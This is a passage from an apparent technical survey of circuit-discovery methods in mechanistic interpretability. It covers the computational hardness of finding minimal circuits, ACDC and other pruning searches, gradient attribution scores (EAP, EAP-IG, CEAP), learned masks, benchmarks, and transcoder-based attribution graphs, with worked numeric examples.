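The necessary row has no such shortcut, and its definition also needs correcting. Every circuit contains the output neuron, so that neuron alone always qualifies unless the problem covers only hidden neurons. Adolfi and colleagues also define the global version in two ways. In the appendix, the set has to share a neuron with every circuit that works on any one input, which gives a problem in Σ₂ᵖ. In the main text, the set has to share a neuron with every circuit that works on all inputs. This adds a quantifier alternation, because there must be a set such that every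 circuit either shares a neuron with it or fails on some input. The paper does not show that this version, which looks harder, is in Σ₂ᵖ.

They also leave open how hard it is to find a subset-minimal circuit of any size, even for one input. This matters in practice because many researchers would accept a circuit with no unnecessary parts even if a smaller one existed.

### Whether hardness explains circuits that fail on new inputs

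Adolfi and colleagues attribute "interpretability illusions", circuits that look faithful on a dataset but fail elsewhere, partly to the gap between NP and Σ₂ᵖ. Their main example is ACDC, a pruning procedure that tests parts one at a time and removes those with little effect on the output. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve problems this hard. They think it works as well as it does because it finds quasi-minimal circuits, in which only one part has to matter. In their view, this is also why the circuits can fail on other inputs, contain unnecessary parts and vary widely with the task and the settings.

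The argument assumes that NP ≠ Σ₂ᵖ, which is equivalent to the conjecture that NP ≠ coNP. The conjecture means that some circuits match their networks on every input but have no short proof that they do. Most complexity theorists believe the conjecture, and other parts of the argument are weaker.

Finding a small circuit that agrees with the network on a finite list of inputs is an NP problem, however long the list is. Researchers could take the ordinary sentences on which the GPT-2 name circuit fails, add them to the dataset and search again, and the problem would still be in NP. Requiring 99% agreement over all inputs wouldn't change much either, because random testing gives a close estimate of the rate of agreement. The problem rises to Σ₂ᵖ only if the circuit has to agree with the network on every one of a vast number of inputs, and most of the reported failures are unrelated to that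 requirement.

The same kind of failure occurs even when checking every input is easy. Simas studied a digit classifier whose input is an image of 16 blocks, each with four possible values, and looked for the fewest blocks that determine its predictions. Eleven blocks were enough for 510 held-out images, but 15 are needed for all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images. For each of the four extra blocks, there are two images that differ only in that block and get different predictions.

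Simas could check all 4.3 billion images because the classifier is a decision tree. Each leaf of the tree gives one prediction for every image whose blocks fall within certain ranges. Suppose two leaves give different predictions, but their ranges overlap on every block we keep. Then two images can match on those blocks and still get different predictions, so the blocks aren't enough. Comparing pairs of leaves this way covers every image without running the classifier on any of them. The blocks are parts of the input, not the network, but the case shows that a small set can look sufficient on test data and fail elsewhere even when the computation isn't hard. The set looked sufficient here because the 510 images didn't include any that exposed the failure.

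The usual methods also probably don't attempt the hard problem. ACDC tests circuits only on the prompts it receives, so it would offer no guarantee about other prompts even if P = NP. Newer methods don't claim to find minimum circuits. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) infers a circuit from an estimated matrix of connections, and the computation required grows roughly with the square of the number of model components included. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which looks for sufficient circuits in simulated nervous systems with realistic wiring, describes its circuit sizes as "best-found, not proven minimal".

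The hardness results show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find the smallest global circuit, or even always tell whether a given circuit is global. Better algorithms can therefore help only up to a point, whatever caused a particular failure.

### Trained networks and worst cases

The networks in the proof do not resemble trained networks. They compute a constant, and finding their smallest circuits is hard because it involves formulas that are hard to analyse. A pruning method could fail on all of them and still work on every network trained so far.

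Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by citing experiments, mostly ones in which circuit-finding methods gave unfaithful or inconsistent results. These results are weak evidence that circuits in those networks are hard to find, because a method that tests too few inputs would fail in the same way on a network whose circuits are easy to find.

They accept that redundancy might make real networks easier to search, since it gives a heuristic more circuits to find. But redundancy helps less when the circuit must match the network on every input, because extra ways of handling common inputs don't help with rare ones.

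Researchers can measure redundancy directly in a small region of a network. A region of 20 neurons has 2²⁰, or about a million, sets to delete, and testing each set on a given input takes one run. Adolfi and colleagues write that this approach also works for every input, but their table of results lists that guarantee only for networks that also have few input neurons. The restriction is justified, because in the formula network at the start of this section, the global question is coNP-complete even for a region containing only the neuron t.

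One recommendation is to look for structure in trained networks that makes the search easier, and to design algorithms that exploit it. Decision trees are a good example of how much structure can help. Checking whether an input can be dropped is coNP-complete for logic circuits in general, but easy for a decision tree because the answer can be read from its leaves.

### From perceptrons to transformers

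All the proofs are about multilayer perceptrons. Adolfi and colleagues argue that they are also relevant to transformers, because transformers contain perceptrons. This inference is fair for searches over single neurons. Turning off all the attention heads leaves a stack of MLP blocks, and these can encode the hard networks, at least in a transformer that uses ReLU and no normalization. A method that always worked on such transformers would therefore work on the hard networks too.

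Most circuit searches in language models treat whole attention heads and MLP blocks as single parts. The hardness carries over to these searches if each neuron of a network that is hard to search gets its own MLP block, but the transformer then needs as many blocks as that network has neurons. GPT-2 small has 12 MLP blocks, and trying all 4,096 sets of them on one prompt is easy. Adding its 144 attention heads raises the number of sets to about 10⁴⁷, which is too many to try. The theorems describe how the work grows as networks get larger, so they don't prove that the search is hard for any one model.

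Using coarser parts also doesn't reduce the number of inputs. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,257, so a circuit chosen from only 12 parts would still have to agree with the model on about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ full-length prompts.

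## Finding circuits by pruning and by gradients

No fast method can always find the smallest circuit unless P = NP, so the methods in use do not guarantee the smallest one. Some remove parts and check whether the circuit still works. Others use gradients to estimate how much each part matters, or train a mask that switches parts on and off.

### Searching for a breaking point

A quasi-minimal circuit agrees with the network and has at least one known part whose removal breaks it. Adolfi and colleagues show how to find one quickly for a single input:

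1. Put the hidden neurons in any order, and consider the sequence of circuits that results from removing them one by one.
2. Start with the full network, which agrees, and the circuit with everything removed, which fails.
3. Test the circuit halfway between these two. If it agrees, it replaces the larger circuit, and if it fails, it replaces the smaller one.
4. Repeat until the two circuits differ by a single neuron.

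Suppose a network has eight hidden neurons, all with the value 1 on the given input. Their outgoing weights are 1, −2, 2, 2, −2, −1, 1 and 1, and the output neuron is a step function with no bias. The weights add up to 2, so the network outputs 1. Removing the neurons in order gives these circuits:

| Neurons removed | Final sum | Agrees with the network |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | yes |
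| 1 to 2 | 3 | yes |
| 1 to 3 | 1 | yes |
| 1 to 4 | −1 | no |
| 1 to 5 | 1 | yes |
| 1 to 6 | 2 | yes |
| 1 to 7 | 1 | yes |
| all | 0 | no |

The search first tests the circuit without neurons 1 to 4, and this circuit fails. It then tests the circuits without neurons 1 to 2 and without neurons 1 to 3, and both agree. The result is {4, 5, 6, 7, 8}, with neuron 4 as its breaking point. This takes three tests, and a network with a million neurons would take about 20.

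Agreement isn't monotone here, since the circuit without neurons 1 to 4 fails but agrees again once neuron 5 is also removed. The search still finds a point where removing one more neuron turns agreement into failure, because it always has one circuit that agrees and a smaller one that fails. There can be several such points, and the search finds only one. In this case it misses the last one, where neuron 8 is enough by itself. If agreement were monotone, there would be only one such point, and the search would find the smallest agreeing circuit in the sequence.

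The circuit it found also includes neurons 5 and 6, which are unnecessary because they only lower the sum. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using gradients or other heuristics to choose a removal order that leads to smaller circuits. If the neurons with negative weights are removed first, followed by 3, 4, 1, 7 and 8 in that order, the sum stays positive until the last neuron is removed, and three tests are enough to find {8}.

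(The algorithm assumes that the empty circuit fails. If it agrees with the network, there is no need to search, since no circuit is smaller.)

The same search works for a list of inputs, with a few more runs per test. If the circuit must match the network on every possible input, each test is a coNP-complete problem. The search would still need only about 20 tests for a million neurons, but each test might take very long. Adolfi and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a quasi-minimal circuit that matches the network on every input.

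### Removing one part at a time

A greedy search removes each part once and puts it back if the circuit then fails the test. In the eight-neuron network, it takes eight tests and ends with {4}, which is a minimum circuit.

The search doesn't always do so well. Suppose hidden neurons a and b are both 1, and the output is step(a − b + 0.5). Without a, the sum is −0.5, so the search keeps a. Without b, it is 1.5, so the search removes b. Now a is unnecessary too, because the bias of 0.5 is enough, but the search has already checked a. Hadad and colleagues therefore say only that a single pass "visits" a quasi-minimal circuit. Here that circuit is the full network, which breaks without a. The search then moves on to a circuit with no breaking point.

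Repeating the pass until no single part can be removed gives a single-removal minimal circuit and takes up to about n² tests for n parts. If the test is monotone, one pass is enough, because a part that was necessary in a larger circuit remains necessary after other parts are removed. In that case, the result is even subset-minimal.

### ACDC

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) turned this kind of search into ACDC, a method for language models. It needs a set of prompts that show the behaviour, a corrupted version of each prompt, and a threshold τ. It measures agreement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's. If the model gives each possible next word probability p and the circuit gives it q, the divergence is the sum of p · log(p/q) over all these words, which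 is zero if the predictions are identical. If the model gives two names probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the circuit gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.037.

ACDC starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. For each edge, it does the following:

1. Replace the value that the edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. Edges that ACDC has already removed also carry their corrupted values.
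2. Compute the average KL divergence over all the prompts.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.

On one task, GPT-2 small has to complete sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. It was less reliable elsewhere. Conmy and colleagues report that it failed in some settings, that its results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts, and that in one case the order in which it tested the edges changed the outcome.

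The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total damage, which can add up over thousands of removals. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on Pythia-1.4b, a model with 80,581 edges, with a threshold of about 0.0006. The resulting circuit had 2.6% of the edges and a divergence of 0.50, about 800 times the threshold. (Their formula for the removal rule compares the whole divergence with τ, not just the increase. Under that rule, the divergence on the prompts used in the search could never exceed τ.)

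Adolfi and colleagues claim without proof that ACDC finds quasi-minimal circuits but not minimal ones. The example with a and b shows that a single greedy pass can end without any breaking point. ACDC also has no fixed pass mark, so it is unclear which test its circuits should pass. With a monotone test, however, a greedy pass does much better than quasi-minimality. The claim is right that ACDC doesn't guarantee minimal circuits, but it doesn't describe well the circuits ACDC finds.

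### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC runs the circuit once for every edge, on every prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids this by estimating the effects of all edges together. It needs a clean prompt x₁, a corrupted prompt x₀ and a metric M, such as the lead of the right name over the wrong one. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the score of an edge from component u to component v as

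score(u → v) = (a_u(x₁) − a_u(x₀)) · ∂M/∂v

Here a_u(x) is the output of u on the prompt x, and ∂M/∂v is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of v, taken on the clean prompt. The score is the change in u's output multiplied by this gradient, the usual linear estimate of the effect on the metric. Two forward passes provide all the activations, and one backward pass provides all the gradients. The method keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

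The estimate is poor when the metric is far from linear. Suppose the metric is min(h, 1), where h is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching h lowers the metric from 1 to 0. But the metric is flat above h = 1, so its slope at h = 2 is zero and EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced a version called EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. It moves the input from x₀ to x₁ in a straight line and averages the slope along the way. For a single number a inside the network, the score is

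(a(x₁) − a(x₀)) · ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂a dα

with the gradient taken at the input x₀ + α(x₁ − x₀). In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct. In practice the integral is a sum over a few points. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* got better results with five steps than with two. (Some versions move the activations in a straight line instead of the inputs. Seth and colleagues give the formula in that form.)

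### Weighting the slopes correctly

An average over the path gives every stretch of it the same weight, even though the activation may change a lot in one stretch and hardly at all in another. Wu and colleagues fix this with a method called CEAP, which uses a quantity known as conductance. If the path has K steps, gₖ is the slope at step k and aₖ is the activation there, the two scores are:

- EAP-IG: (a_K − a₀)/K · (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_(K−1))
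- CEAP: g₀(a₁ − a₀) + g₁(a₂ − a₁) + … + g_(K−1)(a_K − a_(K−1))

CEAP multiplies the slope at each step by the actual change in a over that step. With infinitely many steps, the sum of these products becomes the integral of ∂M/∂a over the values a passes through.

Wu and colleagues prove that conductance has a property they call additive order preservation, and that integrated gradients lack it. The property concerns metrics that are sums of contributions from separate branches of the network. If patching one branch changes such a metric more than patching another, the first branch must get the larger absolute score. Conductance satisfies this because, for such a metric, a branch's score equals the change that patching it causes.

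Their counterexample for integrated gradients has two branches, and an input that moves from 0 to 3. The activation of branch 1 changes unevenly:

| Input | Rise in branch 1's activation | Slope of the metric | Effect on the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

The real effect of branch 1 is 2/3. But its activation rises by 5/3 in total and the average slope is 2/3, so its integrated-gradients score is 10/9. Branch 2 rises steadily from 0 to 3 with a slope of 1/3, so its effect and its score are both 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks branch 1 first, although patching branch 2 has a larger effect. CEAP gives the branches 2/3 and 1, in the right order. (The published scores are 10/3 and 3, because the proof drops a factor of 1/3 from both. The order is the same.)

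In real models, when Wu and colleagues drew new prompts from the same templates, CEAP's circuits changed less than EAP-IG's or about the same amount. CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful, however. Wu and colleagues explain that the scores describe a path along which the whole network moves from the corrupted to the clean prompt. When the excluded edges are held at their corrupted values, the circuit's activations no longer follow that path.

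Neither score captures how branches depend on one another. For example, the metric could be min(v + w, 1) + 0.4u, where u, v and w all go from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 1 on the clean one. The metric is 1.4 for the full network and also for the circuit {v, u}, since either v or w is enough to bring the first term to 1. But both EAP-IG and CEAP give v and w scores of 0.5 each and u only 0.4, so choosing the two top-scoring parts gives the circuit {v, w}, for which the metric is only 1. A greedy search that starts with v does better. It removes v because the metric stays at 1.4, then keeps w and u because removing either would lower the metric.

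*Have Faith in Faithfulness* notes that keeping the n edges with the highest scores often leaves components that do nothing because they have no incoming or no outgoing edges. The paper's greedy selection method avoids this but still relies on the same scores.

### Averaging the scores over prompts

EAP, EAP-IG and CEAP each score edges on one pair of prompts, so their scores describe a single input. To get a circuit for a task, researchers average each edge's score over many pairs and keep the edges with the largest averages. Wu and colleagues point out that the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so averaging the scores amounts to scoring the edges on the metric summed over all the prompts, rather than on any one input.

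Positive and negative effects can then cancel:

| Edge | Score on each prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 on half the prompts, −1 on the others | 0 |
| B | 0.1 on every prompt | 0.1 |
| C | 5 on one prompt in a hundred, 0 on the others | 0.05 |

The method picks B first, even though A matters ten times as much on every prompt and C is crucial for a few of them. The resulting circuit captures the dataset's total behaviour but need not work on any particular input. Prompts on which the model strongly prefers the right answer also count for more, because they tend to produce larger scores.

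ACDC also averages over prompts, but it averages KL divergences, which are never negative. If removing edge A moves the predictions up on some prompts and down on others, both changes raise the average. ACDC can still remove an edge that matters a lot on only a few prompts, because its average effect may be small.

### Learning a mask

Another approach treats the choice of parts as a training problem. Conmy and colleagues adapted an older method, Subnetwork Probing, to do this. Each part gets a number m between 0 and 1, and contributes m times its clean value plus (1 − m) times its corrupted value. Gradient descent adjusts all these numbers together to minimize the KL divergence from the model plus a constant λ times a penalty for keeping parts. A larger λ gives a smaller circuit. At the end, the method rounds every m to 0 or 1.

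Edge Pruning, a method from 2024, applies the mask to edges. IBCircuit, which Seth and colleagues include in their software library CircuitKIT, usually applies it to single neurons and needs no corrupted prompts. It balances task performance against a penalty on how much information the mask lets through. By default, it trains for 1,000 passes over the data.

Training adjusts the mask for all parts at once, so it can account for how they depend on one another. But gradient descent may stop at a suboptimal solution, and rounding the mask values can make a good one worse. In the metric min(v + w, 1), setting the mask to 0.5 for both v and w reproduces the output. If the penalty is the sum of the mask values, this has the same penalty as keeping v alone. Rounding then either keeps both, when one is enough, or removes both, which changes the output. Penalties used in practice push the mask values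 towards 0 or 1 to make this less likely.

Conmy and colleagues used five known circuits to compare ACDC with Subnetwork Probing and with a method that ranks heads by an importance score. ACDC recovered the known edges best on three of the five. This is only a rough measure of quality, since the people who found some of these circuits may have missed parts.

Training a model differently may make its circuits smaller. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and co-workers trained language models in which most weights are zero, and found that the circuits for particular tasks shrank. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to look for circuits in these models. They compared a sparse model, with 3.7 million non-zero parameters out of 110 million, to the ordinary model closest to it in test loss, taking circuits with about 5.2% of the edges from each. On closing a string with the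 right kind of quotation mark, the error was 0.0025 for the sparse model and 0.0026 for the ordinary one. On predicting what follows "else" or "elif" in Python code, it was 0.0034 for the sparse model and 0.0013 for the ordinary one. All four circuits are almost perfect, so a smaller share of the edges might have been enough in either model. The comparison therefore doesn't contradict Gao and co-workers' finding.

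### What the methods guarantee

Most of these methods come with no guarantee of minimality:

| Method | Work for n parts | Inputs covered | Guaranteed minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | about log₂ n tests | one input or a list | quasi-minimal |
| Greedy search, one pass | n tests | whatever the test covers | none, or subset-minimal if the test is monotone |
| Greedy search, repeated | up to about n² tests | whatever the test covers | single-removal minimal |
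| ACDC | one test per edge | an average over prompts | none |
| EAP, EAP-IG, CEAP | a few passes per prompt pair | one pair, or an average over many | none |
| Learned masks | a full training run | an average over prompts | none |

The gradient methods rank the network's parts, and the researcher decides where to cut off the ranking. The resulting circuit doesn't have to pass a test. One could combine these methods with the binary search by removing the lowest-scoring parts first and testing the circuits that remain. This would take only a few extra runs and would guarantee a quasi-minimal circuit, provided that the empty circuit fails the test.

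### How the threshold changes the size

The size of a circuit depends on how faithful it has to be, sometimes dramatically. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, compared two versions of GPT-2 small. Both received the same extra training text, but one also trained on deliberately disturbed inputs, which makes a model more robust. Both chose the right name on more than 99% of the prompts in the name-completion task. Elimadi ranked the 32,491 edges of each model with EAP-IG and recorded how many of the top edges it took to recover a given share of the model's lead for the right name:

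| Share recovered | Edges, standard model | Edges, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The standard model's circuit has 1.6% of all edges at the 70% threshold and 49% at the 95% threshold. Which model has the smaller circuit also depends on the threshold. The standard model's circuit has about half as many edges as the robust model's at 70%, but eight times as many at 95%.

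Elimadi doesn't count anything below 85% faithfulness as a circuit, which excludes the only level where the standard model does better than the robust models. Demanding high faithfulness is reasonable, but nothing in the data singles out 85%. The robust models' advantage at 90% and 95% held up in other models with different strengths of robust training, and with a second collection of training text.

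Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, so the numbers in the table are coarse, and a tie at 1,000 edges may hide a real difference. The numbers are also upper bounds on the size of the smallest circuit, since another method might recover 95% of the standard model's performance with far fewer than 16,000 edges.

ACDC's threshold, τ, has a similar effect. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 values between 0.01 and 0.000001 and chose one for each model by weighing circuit size against divergence. Moving to an adjacent value changed the circuit's size by a factor of about two to three.

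### Benchmarks

Scoring a method on many circuit sizes avoids the need to choose a threshold. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, does this in its track for finding circuits. Entrants submit several circuits or a score for each component. The benchmark then plots faithfulness against circuit size and takes the area under the curve (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). A private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the benchmark.

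An area also combines levels at which two models can rank in opposite orders. In Elimadi's experiment, the area was 0.87 for the standard model and 0.60 for the robust one, although the robust model had a much smaller circuit at 95%.

Bayat Makou and colleagues report that the version of EAP-IG that interpolates the inputs had the best average result on MIB, and that other gradient methods were competitive. In the 2025 competition based on MIB, combining the results of several methods and filtering out components whose effect on the model's behaviour was unstable both worked particularly well. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used the benchmark to test RelP, a replacement for the gradient calculation, on Llama 3.1. It also points out that MIB's circuits consist of attention heads and MLP blocks, so the results are much coarser than those for single neurons.

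EAP-IG did far worse than ACDC when Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits of the same size on a copying task. The input is a sequence like A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and the correct continuation is D. In Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's kept 2–15%.

They attribute the difference to EAP-IG ranking edges one by one, which can select edges that don't connect. The greedy selection from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* might fix some of this. It would not help with redundant edges, such as v and w in the earlier example. ACDC can detect these because it tests each edge in the circuit that remains at that point.

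The circuit sizes in this comparison also favour ACDC. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose its thresholds to balance size and faithfulness, which gave circuits with about 3% to 9% of the edges in these models. EAP-IG had to match those sizes, and might have done well with somewhat larger circuits. Accuracy is also a harsh measure, since a circuit gets no credit for ranking the right word second. The result is strong evidence that ACDC finds better small circuits for this one task, but it doesn't overturn EAP-IG's results on MIB.

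ACDC finds better circuits but takes a lot of compute. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours to extract their circuits, even though their largest model has only 1.4 billion parameters.

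## Graphs drawn for one prompt and connections fixed by the weights

Edge-pruning methods run the network on chosen prompts, so the circuits they find depend on those prompts. A network's weights are the same for every input, so a circuit that researchers could read directly from the weights would not depend on the choice of prompts.

The MLP blocks are the main obstacle to finding connections fixed by the weights in a language model. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Learned features are easier to interpret, but each one is usually spread over many neurons, and how those neurons respond to a change depends on the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that switches on another feature after the block. Patching can confirm this on one prompt, but it can't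 show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the later feature sometimes stays off when a Polish surname appears.

### Transcoders

Their solution is to replace each MLP block with a transcoder, a much wider network with one hidden layer in which only a few neurons are active at a time. Each hidden neuron counts as a feature. If x is the vector that enters the block, the transcoder computes

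- zᵢ = relu(eᵢ · x + bᵢ) for each feature i
- TC(x) = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

The encoder vector eᵢ determines what activates the feature, and the decoder vector dᵢ is what the feature adds to the residual stream. Training minimizes

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term penalizes differences from the original block's output, and the second pushes most features to zero. Each feature computes only one weighted sum followed by a ReLU, which limits how much hidden computation it can contain.

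In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders, an older method that learns features by reconstructing activations instead of a block's computation. The researchers rated 50 features from each without knowing which method had produced them, and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable.

### Activation times weight

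If an earlier feature s has activation z_s, it adds z_s d_s to the residual stream. A later feature t takes the dot product of the stream with its own encoder vector e_t, so the contribution of s to t is

e_t · (z_s d_s) = z_s × (d_s · e_t)

The activation z_s depends on the input, while d_s · e_t is the same for every input. The original MLP blocks have no such fixed number, because s affects t through neurons whose slopes change with the input.

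Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, and a later feature T has the encoder vector (1, 2) and a bias of −1. Three earlier features write to the stream:

| Feature | Decoder vector | Weight to T | Activation, prompt 1 | Contribution, prompt 1 | Activation, prompt 2 | Contribution, prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (1, 1) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
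| C | (1, −1) | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

T's activation is relu(4 − 1 − 1) = 2 on prompt 1 and relu(3 − 1) = 2 on prompt 2. The graph for prompt 1 has edges from A and C, while the graph for prompt 2 has an edge only from B. The weights 2, 3 and −1 are the same on both prompts.

The formula gives contributions to the sum inside T's ReLU, so it describes T's activation only when T is on. If A is 1 and C is 2, the sum is 2 − 2 − 1 = −1 and T is off, although A still contributes 2. The split into contributions is also only as accurate as the transcoder. If the influence passes through an attention head, it is multiplied by an attention score, which changes from prompt to prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues keep these scores fixed at their values on the prompt and do not explain how the model computes them.

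*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) uses the same split to study models of cell biology. It calls the features input-invariant, which is misleading because only the connections between them are fixed.

### What the weights reveal

The dot product of a feature's encoder vector with each token's initial vector shows which tokens activate the feature directly, without running the model on a prompt. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames.

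Dunefsky and colleagues tested this kind of reading by picking features at random and guessing their meaning without seeing any text that activated them. For one feature, the connections pointed to an opening bracket, a surname, a year and a semicolon. They guessed that it responds to semicolons in citations, and the text confirmed this. They used activations on the hidden prompts to decide which connections to follow, so the guess was not based on the weights alone.

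They also studied GPT-2 small on the earlier task of completing the year in which a war ended. In the MLP block that matters most for this task, a few transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance, while it took many more neurons to do the same. But performance dropped sharply when they added the feature ranked 24th, which raised the scores of all years about equally. Adding parts can therefore make a circuit of learned features worse, too.

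### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* to draw attribution graphs, which show how a model produced one particular word. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of all later layers, which makes the graphs shorter. The researchers trained these cross-layer transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

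Putting these features in place of the MLP blocks gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best version predicted the same next word as the original on about half of the test prompts. (These were prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.) To study a single prompt, they make three changes to the replacement model:

- Error nodes add back whatever part of each MLP output the features failed to reproduce on this prompt.
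- The attention patterns stay fixed at the values they have in the original model on this prompt.
- So do the denominators that the model uses to rescale its activations.

The error nodes guarantee that the resulting local replacement model gives exactly the original output on the prompt, so this match is not evidence that the features are right. If the features contributed nothing, the error nodes would supply the entire MLP output and the match would still be exact.

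The graph has nodes for the words of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible next words. An edge between two features is the activation of the first times a weight, as before, but the weight now includes paths through the fixed attention heads. Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so the graph has to be pruned. For each node, the method takes the absolute values of the incoming edges and rescales them to add up to 1. On prompt 1, this gives A 80% of the influence on T and C 20%, even though C lowers T. To find a node's total influence, the method multiplies these shares along each path from the node to the output and adds up the products.

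By default, pruning keeps the nodes that together have about 80% of the influence, which removes roughly nine nodes in ten. For one prompt about an acronym, the graph had 236 nodes with a cut-off of 95%, 55 with 80% and 27 with 70%. The score of a pruned graph measures how much influence remains, not whether the remaining parts would produce the same output on their own.

### Why a graph holds for one prompt

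The activations, attention patterns and error nodes come from a single run, so the graph may be wrong for a different prompt. It also leaves out inactive features, including suppressed ones that would have changed the answer if they had been active.

Sometimes the graph omits an important step even on its own prompt. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this output. It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it, since this step happens in the attention pattern. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and adds this information to the graphs.

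In other cases, error nodes hide the computation. When the model refused a disguised request for malware, Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why, because nearly all the nodes at the disguised words were error nodes.

Researchers check the graphs by changing features in the original model. For "36+59=", the graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, so the last digit was wrong but the size was still about right. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. But after a change, the differences between the internal states of the local replacement model and the original grew considerably over later layers. The graphs are therefore better evidence about nearby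 steps than about long chains of them.

### Global weights and interference

Ameisen and colleagues also tried to describe the connections independently of any prompt. For two features s and t, they added up the decoder vectors that s writes to the layers before t and took the dot product of the sum with t's encoder vector. This "virtual weight" covers the direct path through the residual stream and leaves out attention.

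Many large virtual weights have no apparent role. A model has far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so their vectors cannot all be at right angles, and most pairs of features have some accidental connection, called interference. A significant share of even the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens.

One remedy is to multiply each weight by the source feature's average activation over cases where the target is active. In the earlier example, if prompts 1 and 2 are equally common, this average is 1 for A and 0.5 for both B and C. The adjusted weights are 2, 1.5 and −0.5, so A now ranks above B. If prompt 2 is three times as common as prompt 1, the adjusted weights are 1, 2.25 and −0.25, and B ranks first again. The adjusted weights depend on the choice of text, a dependence that a description based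 on weights was supposed to avoid.

The adjustment also hides inhibition. Suppose a feature D has a weight of −10 to T and always switches it off. D and T are never active together, so D's adjusted weight is zero, although D may be the main reason T stays off. Ameisen and colleagues prefer a version that also accounts for how strongly the target activates, but it hides inhibition too. They add that this version ranks some tiny virtual weights highly, so it does more than remove interference.

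Their other remedy is to look at a narrow domain. They took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed into features for numbers ending in 5. This describes addition across a whole class of prompts and is much more general than the graph for 36 + 59.

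### Combining graphs from many prompts

The software described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) let other researchers draw attribution graphs for models with public weights. By 2026, several groups were trying to combine graphs from different prompts.

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, look for features that carry a particular fact. They edit the model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for instance, and compare the graphs before and after. To rely less on one wording, their software can pool each feature's score Φ over m paraphrases of the fact:

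((Φ₁^ρ + … + Φₘ^ρ)/m)^(1/ρ)

A small ρ favors features that recur, and a large ρ favors features that matter a lot on one paraphrase. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four paraphrases, and another scores 4 on one and 0 on the rest. With ρ = ½, the pooled scores are 1 and 0.25. With ρ = 2, they are 1 and 2, which reverses the order. To keep opposite effects from canceling, the software discards any feature that becomes more active on some paraphrases and less active on others. This could remove a feature that matters on every paraphrase. Friedman and Song released this tool without evaluating it.

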